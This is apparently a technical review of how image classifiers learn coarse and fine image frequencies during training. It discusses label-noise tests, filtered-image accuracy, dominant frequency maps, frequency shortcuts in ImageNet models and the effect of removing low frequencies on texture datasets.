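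The theory of the speed-up is less complete than that of the slow case. In their May 2026 text, Ricci and colleagues conjecture that a neuron can find the altered wave with a number of samples proportional to $N$, up to logarithmic factors, if the wave's variance is about $\sqrt N$. They calculate only the average pull on the weights, and a proof would also have to control the random fluctuations around it. Their conference abstract uses the word "prove" for the speed-up, but they call it a conjecture in the May text. Their model also uses a few strong waves above a flat background instead of a true power law.

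The simulations support the conjecture but do not determine the exact rate. At $N = 300$, 100,000 steps is close to $N^2$, so that run alone cannot show that the number of steps needed grows in proportion to $N$. In another simulation, with $N$ between 600 and 800 and only the altered wave strengthened, the neuron found that wave in far fewer than $N^2$ steps.

Bardone and colleagues prove a related speed-up for data with extra variance along one direction and a fourth-order signal along another. If the random quantities behind the two are correlated, the network needs only a number of samples proportional to $N$ to learn both. In Ricci and colleagues' model, the variance and the signal can belong to the same wave, and the speed-up does not require such a correlation.

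### Amplitude before phase is not low before high

A network could learn amplitudes before phases at every frequency without favoring coarse or fine waves. It could also learn everything about coarse waves, including their phases, before anything about fine ones. Swapping all the phases at once, as in the cotton and lace test, measures the order in which the network learns amplitude and phase but does not show which frequencies it used.

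Both claims differ from spectral bias, which concerns how quickly the output changes with the input. Ricci and colleagues blur this difference when they contrast their work with that of Rahaman and colleagues, which they describe as being about the frequencies of the data. Biderman and colleagues keep spectral bias separate from the order of statistics, but suggest that both might come from a preference for patterns that occur often in the training data. The theorem on equal variances is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of that idea, because every input in the altered class contains the wave whose phase distribution was altered, yet the neuron still needs about $N^3$ samples to find it.

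Phase is sometimes easy to learn. The classes in Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' single-wave datasets differ in the sign of a wave, which is a difference in phase, and a linear classifier easily learns to tell them apart. Phase becomes a higher-order cue only when a pattern can appear anywhere in the image, because averaging over images then removes the pattern. In photographs with a typical layout, a network might therefore learn some phase information as early as the amplitudes.

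Natural spectra connect the two orders. The conjectured speed-up requires the altered wave to be strong, and in photographs the coarse waves are the strong ones. In a 32 by 32 image, $\sqrt N$ is 32. If power falls as one over frequency squared, only waves of up to about three cycles have at least 32 times the variance of a 16-cycle wave. This is only a rough guide because the theory is for large $N$, but it suggests that networks should learn the phases of coarse waves well before those of fine ones. Flattening the spectrum should make the phases of coarse waves about as slow to learn as the rest, at least in a fully connected network.

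## Measurements on natural images during training

Real photographs have no planted cue that an experimenter can scramble, so researchers have to measure indirectly what a network learns from them during training. Some measure function frequency by adding a wave to the labels or tracking the network's output as one photograph blends into another. Others measure image frequency by filtering the test images at each stage of training or calculating which changes to an image would affect the loss.

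### Adding waves to the labels

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues extended Rahaman and colleagues' label-noise test from two handwritten digits to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They mix each label with a uniform guess. If $y$ is the correct label, written as a list with a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, the network trains on

$$\bar y = \bigl(1 - S(X)\bigr)\,y + \frac{S(X)}{10}, \qquad S(X) = \alpha\Bigl(1 + \sin\bigl(2\pi f(\lVert X\rVert - m)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

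where $\lVert X\rVert$ is the overall size of the image's pixel values, $m$ is its average over the dataset and $\alpha$ is at most 0.5. At $f = 0.04$, the noise goes through one cycle each time $\lVert X\rVert$ grows by 25. This $f$ is purely a function frequency, since $\lVert X\rVert$ treats coarse and fine waves alike.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues track when a network learns the noise by subtracting its loss on noisy validation labels from its loss on clean ones, a difference they call noise fitting. Suppose $S$ is 0.5 for an image, so the noisy label gives 55% to the right class and 5% to each of the others. A network that has learned the class but not the noise, and gives the right class 99%, has a clean loss of 0.01 and a noisy loss of 3.07, so its score is −3.06. A network that reproduces the noisy label exactly has losses of 0.60 and 1.68, so its score is −1.08. The score drops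 while a network learns the classes and rises again when it starts to fit the noise. The researchers compare networks by the lowest score each one reaches, which is higher for a network that fits the noise early.

The networks trained for 250 epochs on noise with frequencies between 0 and 0.1. They fitted the lowest-frequency noise almost immediately and never fitted the highest-frequency noise. One Wide-ResNet, a wider version of ResNet, began to fit noise of frequency 0.04 around epoch 150. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more readily.

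One weakness of the score is that it also depends on confidence. If the first network in the example gave the right class 99.9%, its score would be −4.10, even though it would still be ignoring the noise. Wider networks are probably more confident, so this would tend to hide their advantage rather than create it. The experiment is good evidence that spectral bias occurs in ordinary image classifiers. But $\lVert X\rVert$ has little to do with what a photograph shows, so the result doesn't indicate how complex a function the network learns for the real task.

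### Blending one photograph into another

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use a second method that does not change the labels. They blend one validation image into another in equal steps, usually producing 50 to 100 images, and record the network's output for each. They take the Fourier transform of the outputs along this path and calculate the share of the amplitude above a fixed cut-off. This share is again a measure of function frequency. As a check, they applied the method to labels with known noise, and the share rose with the frequency of the noise.

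The CIFAR-10 measurements are averages over 200 pairs of images from each class and 200 pairs from each of the 45 combinations of two classes. As training went on, the network's output became smoother between images of the same class and less smooth between images of different classes. This difference in smoothness was larger in more accurate networks. It also grew with more training data, better augmentation, and self-distillation, in which a new network learns from the outputs of an earlier one of the same design.

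Mixup, an augmentation method that trains the network on blends of two images with blended labels, increased the gap at low strength and reduced it at high strength. This result is harder to interpret than the others because Mixup trains the network on the same kind of images that the test uses.

On ImageNet, the gap also widened during training, but not always for the same reason. In ResNets, the output became smoother within classes, as on CIFAR-10. In CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention, the output sometimes became less smooth both within and between classes, but more slowly within them. The output of ResNet-50 was less smooth within classes whose images varied a lot.

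Between classes, these measurements support the common summary of spectral bias, that networks start with simple functions and move to complex ones. They don't support it within a class, where the correct output is constant, so any fluctuation is an error that training would be expected to remove.

The increase between classes has at least two possible causes. Every path from a cat to a truck crosses a decision boundary, and the share of high frequencies rises if the output switches more abruptly there, even if the boundary itself is no more complicated. The halfway image is also a blend of a cat and a truck, a kind of image the network never had to classify in ordinary training. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that future work use paths made of more realistic images.

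### Label noise along a single wave

The same label-noise method can test image frequency if the noise depends on the image's overlap with one wave instead of on $\lVert X\rVert$. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues fixed the function frequency at 0.038 and tried diagonal waves from coarse to fine. The network was most sensitive to noise along waves of low but nonzero image frequency.

They give three possible explanations and could not separate them:

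- Coarse waves are more common in photographs, so the training images may effectively sample those directions more densely. Basri and colleagues' theory predicts faster learning where data are dense.
- Fine waves have smaller amplitudes in photographs.
- Convolutional networks may favour coarse waves whatever the data.

The first explanation is less straightforward than it sounds, because the 50,000 training images are spread over a wider range along a coarse wave than along a fine one. The coarse wave therefore has fewer images per unit of overlap.

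The second also affects how complicated the noise is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that most images have overlaps between −16 and 16 with a coarse wave and between −1 and 1 with a fine one. At $f = 0.038$, the noise goes through about 1.2 cycles across the first range and 0.08 of a cycle across the second. The noise is nearly constant along the fine wave, so the network has almost nothing to learn there. Choosing $f$ separately for each wave, so that the noise goes through the same number of cycles, would remove this difference. Repeating the test on whitened images would remove the first two explanations and leave the third.

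### Zebras and hummingbirds

Another approach is to ask which classes a network recognises first and whether their spectra are unusual. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* follows its synthetic experiments with ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The method compares the average amplitude of each class at each image frequency:

$$\text{ADCS}^{c}(u,v) = \sum_{c' \ne c} \operatorname{sign}\bigl(E_{c}(u,v) - E_{c'}(u,v)\bigr),$$

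where $E_c(u,v)$ is the average amplitude of class $c$ at frequency $(u,v)$. The name stands for accumulative difference of class-wise average spectrum. Suppose there are three classes, and their average amplitudes at some frequency are 9 for zebras, 6 for container ships and 2 for hummingbirds. Zebras are above both other classes and score +2, ships score 0 and hummingbirds −2. With ten classes, scores run from −9 to +9.

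The measure counts only which class is stronger. If the zebra average fell to 6.1, the three scores would stay the same, even though zebras and ships would be almost impossible to tell apart at that frequency. The measure also ignores phase and variation within a class.

Shunxin Wang and colleagues found that zebras had more energy than most other classes at middle and high frequencies, presumably because of their stripes, while hummingbirds had less energy across almost the whole spectrum. This contradicts their appendix, which describes hummingbirds as having high energy at many high frequencies. They trained ResNet-18 with 16 images per step and tested it on low-pass and high-pass versions of the test images during the first 1,200 steps, or about 19,000 images. Zebras generally had the highest precision and hummingbirds the highest recall. They conclude that networks learn early to use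 large spectral differences between classes.

Early precision and early recall are different kinds of evidence. In a test set of 500 images with 50 per class, a network that labels only five images "zebra", all correctly, has a precision of 100% for zebras and a recall of 10%. It has found a reliable sign of some zebras but misses most of them. A network that labels 200 images "hummingbird", including 45 of the 50 hummingbirds, has a recall of 90% and a precision of 22.5%. It might have learned very little about hummingbirds and be using that label too often.

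The filters could lead a network to overuse the hummingbird label. Both kinds of filter remove energy from every image, so a network that associates low energy with hummingbirds would give that label to more images of every class. Its recall for hummingbirds would rise and its precision would fall. For ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the appendix reports generally higher precision and recall for both classes, so overuse of the label is a less likely explanation in those networks.

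Even if the network learned both classes early, it might not have used the frequencies where their spectra stand out. Zebras also differ from trucks and airliners in their coarse shape and background. Shunxin Wang and colleagues caution against using the measure directly to predict which class a network will learn first. They find which frequencies a trained model uses for each class by calculating dominant frequency maps, which requires removing frequencies one at a time.

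### Filtered images at every epoch

A more direct way to test the role of image frequency is to measure the network's accuracy on filtered images after each epoch. Haohan Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and tracked its accuracy on low-pass versions of the training images. After one epoch, the network correctly classified about 40% of the images filtered to keep only frequencies up to a radius of 4, which is about 49 of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel.

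They also trained a copy on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise. The copy took 300 epochs instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy, and it barely learned to classify the radius-4 images. They think it had no bias towards either coarse or fine content. Alternatively, it may have done poorly on these images because memorising arbitrary labels requires telling similar photographs apart, which blurring makes difficult for any learner.

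Haohan Wang and colleagues attribute the ordinary case to the labels. People label images by what they can see, so coarse content should predict the labels better, and learning it should reduce the loss fastest. As evidence, they trained networks on filtered images and tested them on ordinary ones. Networks trained on low-pass images scored 62% to 77%, depending on the radius, and those trained on high-pass images scored 9% to 20%, where guessing would give 10%. However, the comparison favours the low-pass networks because most of the power in a photograph is at low frequencies, so ordinary test images look much more like low-pass images than high-pass ones.

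Their other comparisons suggest that the training method also matters. Of the five optimisers they tried, only stochastic gradient descent led networks to use high frequencies heavily. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, helped the network learn both coarse and fine content. They suggest that the rescaling makes up for the small amplitude of the fine waves. Consistent with this, batch normalisation sped up training least on images that contained only the coarsest waves.

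A network may lose some of what it learns in the first epoch. Haohan Wang and colleagues found 40% accuracy after one epoch on low-pass images with a radius of 4. Lin and colleagues tested a fully trained ResNet-50 on low-pass CIFAR-10 images with the same radius, and it classified only 16% correctly. The two experiments used different networks, optimisers and test images, so the difference may have other causes.

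### Vision transformers

The best evidence for vision transformers comes from Yulin Wang, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *EfficientTrain*. They trained DeiT-Small on the full ImageNet for 300 epochs and tested it on low-pass and high-pass images. A network can be more accurate on low-pass images just because they keep more useful information, so they chose the two cut-offs to make the fully trained network equally accurate on both sets.

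| Epoch | Accuracy on low-pass images | Accuracy on high-pass images |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46.9% | 23.9% |
| 50 | 58.8% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 63.1% | 53.5% |
| 200 | 68.6% | 64.3% |
| 300 | 71.3% | 71.3% |

By epoch 20, the network had reached about two thirds of its final accuracy on the low-pass images and one third on the high-pass images. Matching the final accuracies is an improvement over comparing bands with arbitrary cut-offs, but the two sets still differ in other ways. High-pass images have lost their average brightness and most of their contrast. A network may need long training with heavy augmentation before it can classify such unusual images, even if it learned the fine details earlier. Equalising the contrast, as Perfetto and colleagues did for human viewers, would help to rule out this explanation.

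Another of their experiments avoids this problem by filtering the training images as well as the test images. Copies of DeiT-Small trained on low-pass images at first improved at almost the same rate as the ordinary network, then fell behind. The more frequencies the filter kept, the later they fell behind. Similar accuracy is only indirect evidence, but together with the table it strongly suggests that this transformer learned coarse content first.

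A network that doesn't need fine detail early in training can use smaller images at that stage. Final accuracy was 80.2% when a low-pass filter was applied to the training images for the first 225 of 300 epochs, compared with 80.3% without the filter. In *EfficientTrain++*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a training schedule that cuts training time by a factor of 1.5 to 3 for many designs, including ResNets.

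A model that sees coarse content first during training does not necessarily depend on it afterward. *FastDINOv2* (2025) applies a similar schedule to DINOv2, a method for training vision transformers without labels. Training converged faster, but the finished model was unexpectedly biased toward high frequencies.

DeiT-Small may also have learned coarse content first partly because of its architecture. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) compares fully trained ImageNet models. ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, was slightly more accurate than ResNet-101 on ordinary images (82.0% against 81.6%). It also beat the ResNets on low-pass images but did worse on high-pass ones. The paper suggests that repeated attention layers act like a low-pass filter, while convolutions act more like high-pass filters. Transformers with convolution-like operations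 or features at several scales did better than ViT-B on the high-pass images. These comparisons don't directly measure the order of learning, but they are a reason not to assume that the timing in the table also holds for convolutional networks.

### Sensitivity is not the same as use

Lin and colleagues followed convolutional networks through training without filtering any images. After each epoch, they calculated how much the loss would change if each pixel of a test image changed slightly. They took the Fourier transform of these gradients and added up the power in each frequency band. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the power peaked first at low image frequencies, then at middle frequencies, and after about 20 epochs at high frequencies, where the peak stayed for the remaining 180 or so. Accuracy on new images rose fastest during the first 15 epochs. ResNet-18 and a reduced version of ImageNet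 gave similar results.

Photographs vary so little along fine waves that even a network that used coarse and fine waves equally would have larger gradients at high frequencies. The larger gradients are therefore not evidence that the network relied on fine detail for 90% of its training. The finished ResNet-50 still classified 82% of images correctly when a filter kept only waves up to a radius of 12, and 16% when the filter kept only the finer waves.

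The measure that Chang and colleagues proposed in 2025 for CLIP models is also based on sensitivity. They take two images from different classes and blend only one frequency band of the first into the same band of the second, leaving the other bands unchanged. For band $k$, the sensitivity is

$$S^k = \text{average of } \sum_q \frac{|z_{q+1} - z_q|}{\lVert x_1^k - x_2^k\rVert},$$

where $z_q$ is the model's raw score for a class at step $q$ and $x_1^k$ and $x_2^k$ are the parts of the two images in that band. Their simplicity score, the ratio of low-band to high-band sensitivity, therefore combines the behaviour of the function with the frequencies of the image. Two photographs usually differ little in the high band, so dividing by their distance makes a given change in output count for more there.

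Chang and colleagues' results illustrate the difference between a model's sensitivity to a frequency band and its use of that band. On CIFAR-10, the pre-trained CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network was slightly more sensitive to the high band than to the low one (0.075 against 0.061). But it reached 62% accuracy with the low band alone. Adding the middle band raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, and adding the high band raised it by only 1.4.

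The score can also change a lot with a little further training. Before fine-tuning, the sensitivities on CIFAR-10 give a ratio of 0.82 for ResNet-50 and 1.12 for ResNet-101, so the larger model counts as simpler. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 reversed the ranking, with ratios of 1.59 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ResNet-101. After fine-tuning, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 scored 3.18, which fits with the weaker performance of transformers on high-pass images.

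During fine-tuning, ResNet-50's sensitivity to the middle and high bands first fell and then rose. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model first adjusted to the new images and then began to overfit. The model had already learned from a huge collection of captioned images before fine-tuning, so these measurements don't show which frequencies CLIP learned first.

When Chang and colleagues smoothed the activation function, the score rose mainly because the model became less sensitive to high frequencies. At one setting, the smoothing raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer versions of its test set from 90.7% to 92.1%. But a higher score isn't better for every purpose, since the same setting lowered the model's accuracy against one type of adversarial attack, which adds small harmful changes to an image, from 41% to 27%.

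### Separating power from predictivity

The filter tests and the gradients both suggest that networks learn coarse content early. In photographs, though, the coarse waves have the most power, and on datasets like CIFAR-10 they probably also predict the labels well. Networks could therefore be learning the strongest waves first, the most predictive waves first, or simply the lowest image frequencies first. An experimenter has to change the photographs to separate these explanations, because more epochs or finer filters would not.

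Lin and colleagues used trained filters to strengthen the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images while keeping the low frequencies as they were. In one version, all classes shared the same filters, so the extra power carried little information about the label. In another version, which had a similar spectrum, each class had its own filters, so the extra power was a strong cue to the label.

In the first few epochs, the gradients developed similarly in both versions and roughly followed the spectrum of the images, but the finished networks differed greatly. Each was tested on images from its own dataset, filtered to keep only frequencies above a radius of 12. The network with class-specific filters was right 68% of the time and the one with shared filters 16%. A network trained on unmodified images scored 27%. So early in training, networks seem to become more sensitive to frequencies with more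 power, even when that power doesn't help to predict the label, much as in Movahedi and colleagues' formula for the start of training.

In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues replaced the low frequencies of each photograph with those of an image from a different class and kept the original label. The low frequencies were still strong but nearly useless for predicting the label. The gradients again began at low frequencies but moved to high ones much sooner than usual. By the end of training, the network classified 64% of ordinary test images correctly from frequencies above a radius of 12, compared with 16% for a network trained on normal photographs. Its accuracy on frequencies up to that radius was at chance.

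The coarse content in this experiment was still a very weak cue to the correct answer, because the replacement always came from a different class. A network that recognised a coarse cat could rule out "cat", leaving nine of the ten classes. Choosing replacements at random from all ten classes would have removed this cue.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that networks first learn whichever frequencies best predict the label. They are also evidence against a fixed preference for low image frequencies, since the early gradients changed when the spectrum did. But the evidence about timing comes from gradients, which measure sensitivity, and from convolutional networks trained with one optimiser. Testing low-pass and high-pass accuracy after every epoch on the same modified photographs would show whether the network also uses strong waves to classify images when it is sensitive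 to them early in training.

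## Removing frequencies from test images and training images

Experimenters can also remove frequencies from test images to measure what a trained model relies on, or from training images to measure what a model can learn without them. Suppose that a coarse wave and a fine wave both predict the label perfectly, and that a trained network uses only the coarse one. Removing the coarse wave from the test images reduces the network's accuracy to chance. But a new network trained and tested on images without the coarse wave may learn the fine one and still classify every image correctly.

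### Dominant frequency maps

*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* introduces a way to find which frequencies a trained network uses for each class. The researchers take images of one class, delete a single frequency from all three colour channels and record how much the network's loss rises. They then restore that frequency and delete the next. The dominant frequency map for the class consists of the frequencies whose removal raises the loss most, usually the top 5%.

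The researchers next apply the map to every test image, whatever its class. The true positive rate is the share of the class's filtered images that the network still recognises. The false positive rate is the share of all other filtered images that it assigns to the class. The researchers count a class as having a frequency shortcut when both rates are high, because the retained frequencies are then enough for the network to assign the label even to images from other classes.

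ImageNet-10 has 50 test images per class, which leaves 450 images of other classes. With the top 5% of frequencies, ResNet-18 gave these results:

| Training images | Class | Recognised without filtering | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| Ordinary | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| Ordinary | Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 4% |
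| With stylised images | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |
| With stylised images | Zebra | 96% | 6% | 0.2% |

The ordinary network labelled 93 of the 500 filtered images "zebra", and 40 of them were zebras. It labelled 112 "container ship", and 27 of them were ships. It recognised Siamese cats as often as zebras but labelled few other images as Siamese cats, so the retained frequencies seem to contain information about cats.

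Stylised training images replace each object's texture, which leaves shape as the more reliable cue. Adding them removed the zebra shortcut but apparently created one for Siamese cats. The network labelled 295 of the 500 filtered images "Siamese cat". It may have been responding to a coarse, cat-like shape in the retained frequencies, or "Siamese cat" may have become its default label for badly degraded images. When the map kept 10% of the frequencies, the false positive rate fell to 10% and the true positive rate was still 88%, which suggests that degradation explains part of the result. Filtering with random maps of the same size would be a useful control.

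A map with 5% of the frequencies can also hold more information than one might expect. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 coefficients per colour channel. Keeping the lowest 5% would preserve frequencies up to about 28 cycles per image, enough for a recognisable thumbnail.

Ranking frequencies by deleting them one at a time can miss important ones. If two frequencies carry the same information, deleting either one barely changes the prediction, because the network can use the other. Both then rank low, even though deleting them together might ruin the prediction.

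The shortcuts varied with the network and the augmentation. ResNet-50 relied less on the zebra map (16% true positives) but had apparent shortcuts for airliners and container ships. AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image changes during training, weakened both of ResNet-18's shortcuts. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, weakened the zebra shortcut but raised the rates for container ships to 88% and 24%.

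The researchers also filtered images with the maps from the ResNet-18 trained on stylised images and showed them to a vision transformer, ViT-B. It recognised 82% of the Siamese cats and 92% of the container ships, with false positive rates of 22% and 25%. They conclude that shortcuts transfer between architectures. This is plausible for the cats, but the ResNet-18 that supplied the maps recognised only 6% of the filtered container ships, so it had no container-ship shortcut to transfer. The transformer used information in those frequencies that the ResNet-18 could not use without the other frequencies.

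### Shortcuts on drawings, paintings and toys

A shortcut should work only when its cue is present. To test this, the researchers collected 70 images for each of ten new classes, in seven styles that include cartoons, paintings, sketches and toys. Each new class is related to one in ImageNet-10, and the network's answer counts as correct if it chooses that related class. Horses replace zebras, which removes the stripes but keeps the body shape. Tabby cats replace Siamese cats, and fishing vessels replace container ships.

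The ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 37% across the ten classes. It classified only 3% of the horses as zebras, but 43% of the fishing vessels as container ships. The network trained on stylised images classified 49% of the tabbies as Siamese cats. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* interprets the horse result as damage from a missing shortcut, and the other two as an illusion of generalisation, in which a familiar shortcut happens to work on new data.

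The full results support this reading only weakly. The network trained on stylised images had almost no zebra shortcut, yet it classified no horses as zebras. Requiring a zebra to have stripes is also sensible. The same network had the highest score on fishing vessels, 64%, without a measurable container-ship shortcut. On tabbies, it scored less than half a point above its own average, while all the other networks scored below theirs.

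Filtering the new images gives a more direct test. With only the container-ship frequencies left, the ordinary ResNet-18 labeled 21% of the fishing vessels and 34% of all the other images "container ship". These frequencies made the label more likely, but they didn't help the network pick out boats. Shortcuts can help on new data that contain the same cue, but the fishing vessels don't demonstrate this well.

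### Searching a thousand classes

The one-at-a-time method has to test every frequency separately for every class, which is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, the standard version of ImageNet. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, replaced it with a random search that moves from large blocks of frequencies to small ones:

1. Divide the 224 by 224 spectrum into 16 square patches, each 56 coefficients wide.
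2. Draw 500 random masks, each keeping 60% of the patches.
3. Filter a sample of training images with each mask and record the network's loss for every class.
4. For each class, keep the masks that give the lowest loss.
5. Divide the surviving regions into smaller patches, draw new masks within them, and repeat.

The later stages use patches 28, 14, 8, 4 and 2 coefficients wide, and up to 2,000 masks. Keeping 60% in each of six rounds leaves $0.6^6$, or 4.7%, of the spectrum. Shifted copies of the grid reduce the effect of where the patch borders fall.

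The search took about 220 hours for ResNet-18 on one graphics processor. The researchers estimate that the older method would have taken 8,500 hours. They scaled up its running time on ten classes, assuming that the time grows in proportion to the number of classes. The new search is faster partly because it calculates the losses for all classes in parallel.

Because the search removes groups of frequencies, it can also find frequencies that matter only in combination. On ImageNet-10, it found masks that let ResNet-18 recognise at least 60% of the images in each of six classes, while the older method did so for two. It doesn't always find the best mask. For zebras, ResNet-18 recognised 80% of the images with the older method's map and 70% with the new one. Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 selected different frequencies that left similar stripes in the filtered images, so a dominant frequency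 map shows one sufficient set of frequencies, and there may be many others.

The table shows how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had a true positive rate above each threshold. CCT is a compact transformer that also uses convolutions.

| Network | Above 10% | Above 50% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

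Strong cases are therefore rare in both convolutional networks and transformers. The class "window screen" stands out because ResNet-18 recognised 66% of its ordinary pictures and 94% of its filtered ones.

Shunxin Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that the network relies mainly on a few frequencies. But they report only true positive rates for these tests, and the search selects masks by the loss on the class's own images. A mask that made every picture look like a window screen would therefore score very well. This is plausible because keeping scattered patches of a spectrum can leave regular stripes or grids in the picture, and a window screen is a fine grid. Counting how many filtered images from other classes received the label would show whether this happened.

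The word "shortcut" also fits poorly at the lower thresholds. After the third round, when the masks still kept 22% of the spectrum, ResNet-18 had 642 classes above 50%. The researchers note that these filtered images looked almost unchanged, so a network that still recognises them may simply be robust to filtering.

Comparing CCT with ResNet-50 supports the same conclusion. Both classify about 80% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. CCT has far more shortcut classes by this measure, yet it scored 57.7% on images with added noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions, against 48.9% for ResNet-50. The measure may partly reflect how well a network copes with missing information.

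The researchers also compared the two groups of classes on several other test sets. Networks did better on shortcut classes than on the rest for ordinary images, corrupted images and images with small adversarial changes, possibly because classes that a network can recognise from 5% of the spectrum are easy in general. On ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, paintings and other renditions, networks did worse on the shortcut classes. General easiness cannot explain this reversal, so it is the best evidence in the study that networks rely on photographic texture to recognise many of these classes.

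### Filtered images are unfamiliar images

The main objection to test-time filtering is that the model was not trained on filtered images. A drop in accuracy may mean that the deleted frequencies were important, or that the filtered images were so unlike the training images that the model could no longer use the remaining frequencies.

The simplest example is frequency zero, the average brightness. Deleting it from a photograph with an average of 120 lowers every pixel by 120 grey levels. Deleting a fine wave may change every pixel by less than one grey level. Even if the network used both equally, deleting the average would probably do more damage.

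The dominant frequency maps and the hierarchical search both face this objection. False positive rates can reveal a network that gives the same answer to every strange image, but the images are still strange. One way to reduce the problem is to replace a frequency with the same frequency from another test image instead of setting it to zero. This keeps its strength within the normal range, as in the experiments that scramble one of two cues.

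Training and testing on images with the same filter avoids the objection more completely. Yulin Wang and colleagues did this when they found that low-pass filtering left a transformer's early progress almost unchanged. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* does the same for its main accuracy results. However, this approach no longer tests the original network, and the retrained one may use cues that the original ignored.

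### Training without the lowest frequencies

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* covers six kinds of images in which texture matters: colorectal tissue, textiles, ground terrain, AI-generated pictures, galaxies and satellite views. It uses CIFAR-10, where objects have clear shapes, as a comparison. The researchers trained a network from scratch for each set of deleted frequencies.

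They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform whose waves come in half cycles. Its coefficients form a square, with those for the coarsest waves in the top-left corner, and the researchers deleted them one diagonal at a time. The first diagonal has one coefficient, proportional to the average value of the colour channel. The second has two, one for a gradual change from left to right and one for a gradual change from top to bottom. The first eight diagonals contain only 36 coefficients. A diagonal is only roughly a frequency band, since the slanted waves on it are coarser than the horizontal and vertical ones.

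Deleting low diagonals raised ResNet-50's accuracy by up to 10% on images of tissue, textiles and terrain and on AI-generated images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3%. In-distribution accuracy fell by about 1% on images of galaxies and satellite images.

Most of the benefit came from the first coefficient, at least on the two datasets with detailed results. The table gives accuracy averaged over six training settings.

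| Diagonals deleted | Terrain, ResNet-50 | Terrain, ViT-Small | Tissue, ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0% | 57.5% | 78.5% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 61.1% | 82.1% |
| 8 | 75.9% | 61.7% | 82.2% |

Removing each image's average colour and brightness produced seven of the eight points ResNet-50 gained on terrain. The low-frequency shortcut in these datasets therefore seems to be mostly overall colour and brightness, with coarse layout playing a smaller part. Consistent with this, a separate test found that deleting low frequencies from only the brightness channel or only the colour channels worked less well than deleting them from both.

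Deleting low frequencies helped in ten of the twelve combinations of three texture datasets and four networks. The exceptions were the two vision transformers on textiles. The textile pictures show people wearing the fabrics, so they contain backgrounds and body shapes that extend over many low frequencies. The researchers suggest that the transformers' bias toward coarse content made these features harder to overcome. Some transformer results were also unstable. At one setting, accuracy on terrain fell from 59.7% to 34.7% after three deletions, then reached 62.5% after seven.

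### Did the networks prefer a worse cue?

The researchers claim that their networks relied on low frequencies even though higher ones predicted the labels better. They support the first half of this claim by deleting one diagonal at a time from the test images of a network trained on full images. On terrain, deleting the first diagonal lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, far more than deleting any fine diagonal did. This is test-time filtering again, and removing the first diagonal makes an image most unusual, so the drop probably overstates the network's reliance on low frequencies.

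The retraining results are stronger evidence. The network trained on full images had the same information as the network trained without the average colour, plus the average colour. It could have matched that network's 76% on terrain by not using the average colour, but the extra information led training to a worse solution, which scored 69%.

The researchers could delete most of the spectrum, starting from the highest frequencies, with little loss, so the finest frequencies were not necessarily the best predictors. The roughly 50,000 higher-frequency coefficients would be expected to contain more information about a texture than the one or few coarse coefficients below them, but it is striking that the coarse ones interfered with prediction.

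Average colour may have been an ordinary shortcut. If most training photographs of gravel came from one sunny afternoon, for instance, brightness would predict "gravel" well in the training set but less well on new photographs. A network that used brightness would then be relying on a cue that was highly predictive during training and no worse than the alternatives.

Another possible explanation is that rescaling strengthened the remaining waves. The researchers divided each version of the dataset by its own standard deviation. If differences in average brightness accounted for, say, 36% of the variance, removing them would shrink the standard deviation to 80% of its old value, and rescaling would then make every remaining wave 25% stronger. Fine detail might then be easier to learn even if average brightness had never been misleading.

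An experiment could separate these explanations by giving each image the average colour of another image chosen at random, in both training and testing. This would keep the variance but destroy the cue. If accuracy rose as much as it does after deletion, the colour cue was the problem; if it stayed low, the change in strength would be the better explanation.

### New conditions and pretrained models

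The largest gains, up to 40%, were on test images with artificial fog. Fog mainly changes low frequencies, and networks trained on full texture images lost as much as 70% of accuracy when it was added. But the researchers filtered the test images after adding the fog, so the filter removed much of it. The gain therefore reflects both cleaner test images and a change in what the networks had learned. On blurred images, which lose fine detail, the same treatment raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others.

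NICO++ contains real photographs of 60 kinds of objects against six kinds of background, such as grass, rock and water. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on four backgrounds and tested it on a fifth. Deleting low frequencies improved accuracy in nine combinations of backgrounds, by 8% in one and 4% in another. The photographs had no artificial corruption for the filter to undo, so these gains are better evidence that coarse background cues had been misleading the network. Accuracy on corrupted galaxy and satellite images also rose by 3% to 7%, despite the small in-distribution loss.

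For large pretrained models, the researchers kept the image network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its outputs. The results varied:

| Model | Task | Effect of deleting low frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Terrain | Up to 1.5% better, and 4% better on corrupted images |
| DINOv3 | Terrain | Stable at first, then worse |
| CLIP | Terrain | Sharply worse |
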